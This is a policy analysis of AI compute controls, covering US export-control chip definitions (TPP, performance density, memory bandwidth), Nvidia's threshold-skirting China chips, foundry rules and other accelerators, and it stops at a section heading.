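# Keeping compute controls robust to hardware and algorithm substitution

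## What compute controls regulate and how substitutes weaken them

Compute controls are legal rules that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power needed to build and run it. They take two main forms. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it ships powerful AI chips to certain countries or customers. Training thresholds impose duties, such as risk assessments and incident reports, on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first training threshold. The European Union adopted its own threshold in the AI Act of June 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

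Each of these rules relies on a numerical threshold that regulators chose with particular chips and training methods in mind. Developers can instead use accelerators from other makers, larger quantities of weaker chips, analog or brain-inspired hardware, machines spread over several sites, or algorithms that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Whether the rules still work after such substitutions depends on what each rule measures.

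### Operations, speed and hardware

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures how much work has been done, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast hardware does it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. People often write "FLOPS" for either one, which causes confusion in legal drafting.

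AI developers do most of their computing on accelerators, chips built to run AI calculations quickly. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers.

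A small example connects chips, time and operations. Take an accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one such chip at full speed does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, or about 10²⁰. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they manage 40 per cent of peak. A developer with 10,000 of them then gets through

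10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP per day

and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips the same job takes about 290 days. Chips and time trade against each other, so a limit on hardware slows a developer down without, by itself, capping the total.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. Inference for millions of users can still use far more compute in total than training did. Barnett concludes that governments will find training much easier to restrain than use, because once the weights exist, an authority has to watch far smaller clusters, and anyone with a copy of the weights can make another.

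### A chip, a training run and a facility

The rules now in force define three different objects.

Compute controls regulate chips, among other things. Entry 3A090 of the US control list requires a licence to export a chip to China and certain other destinations if its "total processing performance" (TPP), its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, reaches a set level. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and administers these controls, has already rewritten the entry once, in an October 2023 rule that replaced the original test with new paragraphs (Federal Register, 2023). A chip that needs a licence can still be sold if BIS approves the application, and BIS can change how it reviews applications without changing the definition, as it did in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

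Compute controls also regulate training runs. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and so places extra duties on its provider. Similarly, Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats such a threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter that helps regulators decide which models to examine more closely, with later tests used to judge danger.

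The newest compute controls apply at the level of the facility. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence for advanced chips they know will go into a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

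A chip has a fixed specification when it leaves the factory, and a customs officer can look it up. A training run leaves nothing physical to inspect at a border, and regulators depend on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking those figures. A facility can expand, divide its machines between buildings or change its customers after the chips arrive.

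Chip and facility rules also set their thresholds in operations per second, while training rules use total operations. Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of threshold, asking for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on well-networked clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed completes 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could finish a reportable run quickly, but slower machines could still do the same run given more time.

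### Why governments chose compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and a government could in principle regulate any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for choosing compute, largely because it is physical.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or storage, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images can't show what software a data centre is running.

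Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip has finite throughput, so capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm or a set of weights, the owner loses control of it because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and read their speed, memory and bandwidth from a specification sheet, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. Heim adds that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so duties such as protecting the weights from theft can apply from the first day. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

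Compute controls are easier to apply because only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced chips and ownership of compute is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation: compute-centred rules persist because they suit the procedures export-control agencies already had. Officials knew how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure, and they could apply those methods to chips. This explanation has some merit, and Sastry and colleagues would probably agree that ease of enforcement was part of the attraction. Something easy to license is a sensible target if dangerous capability also depends on it, so the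 disagreement is over how closely compute and dangerous capability are linked.

### The four premises

That link is only one part of the argument behind compute controls. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Scale: dangerous capability takes a large amount of compute.
2. Hardware: that much compute takes hardware that an outsider can identify.
3. Measure: the quantity named in the rule captures that hardware, or the work it does.
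4. Authority: the enforcing body can see the hardware or the work, and can restrict it.

A control depends on all of these assumptions. Barnett, writing about a possible international ban on large training runs, gives a shorter list of two: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Such a ban would be much stricter than present law, but licence requirements and reporting duties depend on the same assumptions, with less at stake if they fail. The assumptions can also fail gradually.

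The evidence for the scale premise is mostly historical. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years, and developers paid for it because the results kept improving. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws" to this pattern, equations in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise. Prediction error doesn't directly measure what a model can do, though, and particular abilities can appear abruptly as a model grows.

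Algorithmic progress undermines this premise. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. In the example above, a job that occupied 10,000 chips for 29 days would a year later need between about 170 and 3,300 chips for the same period. This range is too wide to say much about timing. Heim replies that a developer cannot, at any given moment, use less compute and keep the same performance, since competition already pushes everyone to economise. He adds that a regulator need not keep controlling a fixed level of capability as the compute it requires falls, because society may learn to cope with models that once looked alarming. But Barnett is concerned with models capable of catastrophe, and relying on society to learn to cope with those is much riskier.

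Analog, neuromorphic and optical devices, which compute with voltages, spikes or light, could weaken the hardware premise. If one of them could train a large model, an inspector who knew only GPUs might not recognise it. These devices also weaken the measure premise, because a circuit that adds currents performs no floating-point operations to count.

More ordinary substitutes also weaken the measure premise. A developer can buy many chips that each fall below a per-chip limit, or an accelerator that scores low but performs well in practice. If the limit applies to facilities or reported runs, the developer can divide the work. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

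Extra inference is another way around a training threshold. A model can become more capable when its user lets it reason for longer or generate many answers and pick the best, and none of that compute counts toward the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) rightly distinguishes this from algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed for training, whereas extra inference adds capability without further training. The premise that capability requires a great deal of compute may still hold, but the rule does not count the compute used for inference. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need very heavy inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that a strict regime would monitor anyway.

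The authority premise depends as much on politics as on engineering. Smuggled chips leave no records for an investigator to follow. When distant groups of chips train a model together over ordinary internet connections, exchanging updates only rarely, there is no single site to inspect or switch off. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way across continents, though it is unclear how far the method can keep up with the frontier. A regulator may also have no power over accelerators made in a country that refuses to cooperate, even if everyone knows about them.

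### Coverage gaps and loss of leverage

These substitutes can weaken a rule in two ways. One is a coverage gap, in which the rule's wording does not cover the substitute. The other is a loss of leverage, in which the rule legally covers the substitute but no longer restrains the people it targets.

Remote access to chips is a recent gap in the coverage of compute controls. US rules required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered. Such a company could instead rent time on the same chips in a third country without receiving a shipment. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to data centres that supply large amounts of compute in this way. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from getting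 round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the exact size of the old gap is in dispute.

China's own chips illustrate loss of leverage. A performance-based definition covers a fast enough Huawei accelerator as well as an Nvidia one. But if Chinese firms design and make the chip and install it in a Chinese data centre, no exporter applies for a US licence, and better drafting would not change that. The assessments that Ansari reviews differ on how much leverage the United States has lost so far. One puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key segments, while another finds domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

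The same substitute can cause either failure, depending on the rule. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a worrying capability from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could then train models with that capability below the EU threshold, creating a coverage gap, though the European Commission has the power to lower the threshold. US export controls would still cover the same chips, but a developer would need fewer of them and might already own enough.

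Fixing one failure can also worsen the other. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which export controls that are too strict speed up the growth of the target country's own chip industry. If that model is right, each coverage gap the US closes gives Chinese buyers another reason to order from Huawei.

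## Defining a controlled chip by its performance

An export rule for AI chips has to separate the processors that train large models from the billions of ordinary ones in phones, cars and laptops. BIS does this with numerical thresholds in entry 3A090 of the control list, and it has changed which metrics it uses since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company whose products were the main target, has twice designed chips to fall just below the thresholds.

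### The October 2022 test

The original entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition made sense because large models train on thousands of chips that constantly swap partial results, and slow links leave them waiting.

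Both limits closely matched the performance of the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the time. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB/s. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both limits.

A chip fell outside the entry if it failed either condition. Nvidia left the AI arithmetic performance of both chips unchanged, cut their link speed to 400 GB/s and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The cut had to be permanent because BIS had anticipated software limits that customers could undo, and the entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate.

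The slower links seem to have hindered buyers fairly little. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that some chips not covered by the entry were nearly as good for training AI models as those it covered. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained V3, a model close to the best Western ones of its day, on 2,048 H800s.

Exporters also found the first test hard to calculate. Commenters told BIS that "operations" had no definition in the rule and no consistent meaning in the industry, and BIS agreed the measure was ambiguous. The bit length was also a problem, because the 2022 text defined it as the highest bit length of any input or output. An A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add up the products in 32 bits, so on a literal reading its score was 312 × 32 = 9,984, twice the figure BIS evidently intended.

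### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS replaced the whole test. The formula now reads, in the text set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is now the length of the larger input to the multiplication, which fixes the A100's score at 4,992.

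Exporters must also follow three conventions. They must use the number format that gives the chip its highest TPP, and the highest speed the manufacturer claims for it in a manual or brochure. That speed must be for "dense" matrices, because some chips run faster by skipping zeros in specially prepared data. Nvidia advertises its H200, an H100 with better memory, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with zero-skipping. The dense figure is half that, so the H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

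BIS dropped the transfer rate condition. (It told one commenter that it had kept the parameter, but the revised entry contains no such condition.) That was enough to catch both of Nvidia's China chips, because the A800 scores 4,992 and the H800 15,832, both above the 4,800 threshold, which applies regardless of performance density. Officials instead credited a new limit on performance density, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

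### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It addresses a different workaround, in which a buyer replaces one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined performance. A small chip made with the H100's technology has the same performance density as the H100, even though its TPP is lower.

The two measures combine into a grid. For chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres, it looks like this:

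| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Paragraph .a covers the chips that worried BIS most, and licence applications to send them to China faced a presumption of denial. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large systems. An exporter could ship these to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, after giving BIS 25 days to object.

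In effect, the grid sets a minimum area of silicon for each level of performance. A data-centre chip with a TPP just below 2,400 stays outside the entry if its silicon covers more than about 750 square millimetres. At 2,400, the requirement jumps to more than 1,500 square millimetres, well beyond the largest single piece that standard chipmaking equipment can print. The density limit therefore makes uncontrolled computing power expensive, because the buyer has to pay for a lot of silicon that does little computing.

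The terms are easier for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The entry covers them only from a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density, and even then the notification route is open. BIS wanted to avoid catching more and more consumer products as those products improved. As a result, whether a chip is controlled can depend on how it is marketed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,280 and brought it under the entry. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700 and so falls below the threshold. Its density is above 7, so the same silicon would fall under paragraph .a in a product sold for data centres.

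A buyer can ignore the label. Gaming cards have less memory than data-centre chips and lack their fast links, which makes them harder to use for training a very large model, but neither TPP nor density measures these differences.

### The H20

Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, reports described three new Nvidia chips for China, each just below a different limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, against a density limit of 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 is below the 1,600 at which the density limit starts to apply.

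Nvidia's published specifications show what it gave up in the H20 and what it kept:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
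| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 does arithmetic at 15 per cent of the H100's speed. But BIS no longer counted the links between chips, so Nvidia could restore them to full speed. The H20 also reads its own working memory faster than the H100 does. BIS had never counted this rate, called memory bandwidth, and its 2022 test expressly left out traffic to memory chips.

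Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model generates text. The model produces one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. At 4,000 gigabytes a second, an H20 can read the weights about 57 times a second, so it produces at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The limit for an H100 is about 48. The H20 needs less than 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity to do this, so removing the rest would not slow the output for that user.

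The H20's advantage disappears as more people share the chip. One pass through the weights can serve many conversations at once, so each additional conversation requires more arithmetic but little more reading of weights. Ignoring the memory that the conversations themselves occupy, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. With more users than that, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. The same ratio applies to training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, so a job that fills 10,000 H100s would need roughly 67,000 H20s.

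TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training but a poor measure of its value for inference. In 2023 BIS said the new parameters were meant to ensure that it controlled chips for AI training, and by that standard leaving out the H20 was defensible. BIS's aims have since widened, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the concern as computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A limit on arithmetic alone is too narrow to control the chips used for running them.

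The government later restricted the H20 without changing the definition. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would put the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had given itself this power in the 2022 rule, which lets it notify individual companies that certain exports need a licence. Such a notice works quickly, but it binds only the firms that receive it, and other designers cannot look up the limit. The government changed its mind about the H20 within months.

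### Adding memory to the rules

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control memory as a separate product. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Almost every leading AI accelerator uses it, and BIS described certain HBM as important for advanced computing. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre, while an ordinary graphics memory chip delivers less than 1 GB/s per square millimetre.

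South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, so a rule limited to American goods would have achieved little. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that BIS also added HBM to its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS uses such rules to claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

This closed a gap, because a Chinese company designing its own accelerator needs HBM and could previously import it. But it did not restrict the H20. Paragraph .c excludes memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, on the theory that the limits on processors cover the combined product. The H20 was below those limits, so it could still be exported with its 96 gigabytes of HBM.

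BIS finally used memory bandwidth alongside TPP in January 2026, but in a rule that loosened the controls. It began reviewing applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It named two qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above that chip's specifications.

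These chips still belong in 3A090.a and still need a licence. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an applicant must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that the buyer screens remote users. For each product, the computing power sent to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to American customers, so every additional model that qualifies has its own allowance. A Chinese company's data centre can get case-by-case review if it is in China, but still faces a presumption of denial if it is in another country.

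The bandwidth definition is carefully drafted. It counts all traffic between the processor and dynamic memory, the standard kind, whether or not that memory sits in the same package, unless the exporter has already counted the traffic as interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore gains nothing by replacing HBM with a larger number of graphics memory chips. The definition excludes static memory built into the processor, which some designers of inference chips rely on heavily. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. This is a considerable improvement, because TPP had until then been based on the performance the manufacturer advertised.

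But the bandwidth limit only affects how BIS reviews chips that 3A090 already covers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,368, a density of 2.9 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s would exceed the January limit but fall outside 3A090, because the definition still has the gap that excluded the H20. BIS would have no application to review unless it had sent the exporter a notice.

### Low-precision arithmetic

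TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score by quoting a different number format. For many chips this works exactly. An H200 does 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 1,979 trillion in 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,832 in both formats.

The formula counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. That was a fair approximation when developers trained in 16 bits and used shorter formats mainly for inference. But if 8-bit training produces an equally good model, each 8-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, and a fixed TPP limit allows twice as much useful work. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 can do about 150 trillion operations per second in 16 bits, 300 trillion in 8 bits or 600 trillion in 4 bits.

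DeepSeek has already trained a model, V3, with most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit floating point. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode and trains in 16 bits at up to 312 trillion operations per second. The H20 has an 8-bit mode that runs at 296 trillion. For a developer who can train in 8 bits, the H20 therefore comes within about 5 per cent of the peak speed of the A100, the chip that BIS originally set out to restrict, with less than half its TPP.

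Some newer chips more than double their speed when the numbers they process are half as long, which raises their TPP. Nvidia lists its B300 at about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second in 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, and at 15,000 trillion in 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000. Since the highest score counts, the 4-bit mode determines how the entry classifies the chip. This partly offsets the loosening. A designer who wanted a low score could slow down only the 4-bit mode, but the customer would lose some 4-bit speed.

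Mixed formats also raise the score. Many developers store weights in 4 bits and multiply them by 16-bit data. If a chip does this in a single step, the operation counts as 16-bit because the larger input sets the bit length. The zero-skipping convention favours the designer instead. A chip with slow dense arithmetic and a very large gain from skipping zeros would have a low TPP, but a developer who had prepared a model for it would get the full speed. No major training chip currently works this way, so this weakness is still hypothetical.

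### Chiplets and idle silicon

Many designers now assemble a processor from several small pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. These dies are called chiplets. Exporters must add up the TPP of all the processing units on an integrated circuit and count the area of all its logic dies, so dividing a processor inside its package gives no advantage under the controls. The MI325X has eight compute dies that would each have a TPP of about 2,600 alone, but the entry treats it as one chip with a TPP of about 20,900.

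Dividing a processor into separately packaged chips is a better test of the density limit. If a designer splits an A100 into halves scoring 2,496 each or thirds scoring 1,664 each, the pieces fall under paragraph .a because their density is 6.0. Quarters score 1,248 each, and the entry doesn't cover them. An H100 would have to be split into ten chips for each to score below 1,600. Those chips would need their own packages and memory, and they would communicate over links much slower than the wiring inside a single die. The density limit therefore makes the workaround worse for the buyer, but it has no effect on chips below 1,600.

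The small chips would remain uncontrolled even if they were mounted together on a circuit board. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip, but BIS explained that both entries are based on the performance of a single chip. BIS refused to exempt civilian equipment containing just one covered chip, because the exemption would have made the entry easy to evade. It also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries so that, for example, an accelerator with encryption features would still be controlled if it were classified under encryption.

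The definition of area counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older planar transistors. However, a processor made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, which leaves its performance density undefined. The limit of 4,800 would still apply to it. The original entry also had a separate line for analog circuits, whereas paragraphs .a and .b now refer only to "digital processing units".

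Idle modern silicon does count towards the area, and the H20 depends on this to stay out of paragraph .a. Nvidia builds it from the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled or slowed. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. If BIS had counted only the silicon in use, and that came to 400 square millimetres or less, the density would have been at least 5.92 and the H20 would have fallen under paragraph .a. BIS did benefit in one way, because every H20 used up a die that could have become an H100.

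### The foundry presumption

All these limits assume that somebody knows a chip's TPP. Designers such as Nvidia know the TPP of their own chips, but most designers send their layouts to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, which may have to take the customer's word for what the finished chip will do. A Chinese company could set up a firm in a third country, order an accelerator through it and describe the chip as something harmless.

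In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the change as help for foundries, and for the companies that package and test chips, in complying with the existing rules. When such a company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. BIS allowed three ways out:

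- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028.

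Transistor count is a much cruder measure than TPP, but the foundry can work it out without trusting the customer. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre or, in a close case, counts them from the design file. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors and an H100 about 80 billion, so both are far over the limit. But a chip just under the limit could still have a TPP above 4,800. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the H100's proportion of arithmetic hardware would have a TPP of 15,832 × 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 5,900. Passing the transistor test removes only the presumption, and a foundry that knows the true TPP must still apply for a licence, but the presumption exists for foundries that don't know the TPP.

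The second and third routes also let a foundry serve a designer that BIS had never approved. BIS narrowed them in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to large data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options for a designer without approved or authorised status depend on where it is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS aimed to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies may suffer.

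The change makes it harder to approve a small chip from an unknown designer without scrutiny, which is sensible because transistor count is only a loose guide to performance. It also makes the result depend on ownership, which a foundry is poorly placed to check. A front company could still look like an ordinary customer if it hid its real parent and was registered in a country without a licence requirement.

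## Other digital accelerators and larger numbers of weaker chips

A developer who cannot get a controlled GPU can look for another kind of digital processor or buy a larger number of slower chips. US rules are robust to a change of processor because entry 3A090 is based on a count of operations and applies to any chip with a digital processing unit. They are much less robust to the use of slower chips in bulk, especially when a Chinese company designs and makes them.

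### TPUs, Trainium and a wafer-sized chip

Google's latest TPU comes in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their peak speeds as 12,600 and 10,100 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying these speeds by four bits gives TPPs of 50,400 and 40,400, compared with 15,832 for the H100. Google's specifications omit the silicon area, so the density is unknown, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a at any density.

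Amazon's Trainium3 is a harder case because its treatment could depend on how BIS classifies one number format. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2,517 trillion operations per second in 8 bits, for a TPP of 20,136. Its 4-bit and 16-bit scores are lower, at 10,068 and 10,736, and the highest score counts, so Trainium3 belongs in paragraph .a. That score is just under the January 2026 limit of 21,000, and the chip's memory bandwidth of 4,900 GB/s is below the limit of 6,500, so an application to export it to China could qualify for case-by-case review. But Trainium3 also runs at 671 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits in memory but uses only 19 of them when multiplying. If BIS counted TF32 as a 32-bit format, the score would be 21,472, and the application would face a presumption of denial.

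The American company Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2024) advertised its WSE-3 at 125 petaflops, or 125,000 trillion operations per second. The Next Platform says the matching figure for a full cluster includes zero-skipping, which TPP does not count. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, puts the previous model at 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Cerebras says the WSE-3 is twice as fast, which suggests a dense speed of about 15,000 trillion and a TPP of about 240,000, equal to that of 15 H100s. The wafer's area is 46,225 square millimetres, so its density is only 5.2, lower than the A100's, partly because memory takes up much of the wafer.

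The table adds an Intel server processor for comparison.

| Chip | Fastest dense speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Silicon (mm²) | Density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 (4-bit) | 50,400 | Unknown | Unknown | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 (4-bit) | 40,400 | Unknown | Unknown | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 (8-bit) | 20,136 | Unknown | Unknown | 3A090.a |
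| Cerebras WSE-3 | About 15,000 (16-bit) | About 240,000 | 46,225 | About 5.2 | 3A090.a |
| Intel Xeon 8592+ | About 380 (8-bit) | About 3,040 | About 1,526 | About 2.0 | 3A090.b |

Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them, so a rule on shipments has less effect on their customers. The November 2026 rule on data centres matters more for them. It also uses TPP, so it applies equally to very different machines. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese companies corresponds to about 758 H100s, 238 TPU 8ts or 50 Cerebras wafers.

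### Server CPUs and the price of neutrality

A test that applies to every type of chip also covers processors that BIS probably never meant to control, including some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's ordinary software. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some CPUs had crossed the thresholds. Three Tachyum Prodigy models and Tesla's D1, which CSET classes as a CPU, might need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for the quicker notification route. These chips score highly because their designers added units that multiply whole matrices, so that customers can run AI models without a separate accelerator.

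CPU makers rarely publish operations per second, so CSET estimates them by multiplying the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores at their boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, the chip can do about 380 trillion operations per second. At the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP would be about 1,990 and its density 1.3, and it would fall outside the entry. CSET uses the boost speed but notes that BIS has not said which one exporters should use.

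CSET expected more CPUs to cross the thresholds. By its method, Intel's later 128-core Xeon 6980P has a TPP of about 6,700, which puts it in paragraph .a. This is higher than the A100's TPP, although the Xeon reads its memory at less than half the A100's rate. The H20 scores below the thresholds but would be a far better purchase than the Xeon for serving a large language model.

Such over-inclusion puts Intel's sales in China, which made up 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue, at risk. CSET warns that customers who fear losing access to American CPUs may switch early to Chinese designers such as Loongson. But if CPUs were exempt, Chinese cloud companies could run models on imported CPUs and save their scarce accelerators for training. A chip designer could also exploit the exemption by attaching ever larger matrix units to a few ordinary cores and labelling the chip a CPU. CSET expects Intel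 to respond to the controls by disabling the matrix units in chips for China, as it once did with another feature. If so, the neutral test would reduce the AI performance of Intel's chips in one market and leave most of its business intact, which seems a reasonable trade-off for closing off the exemption.

### What replaces one fast chip

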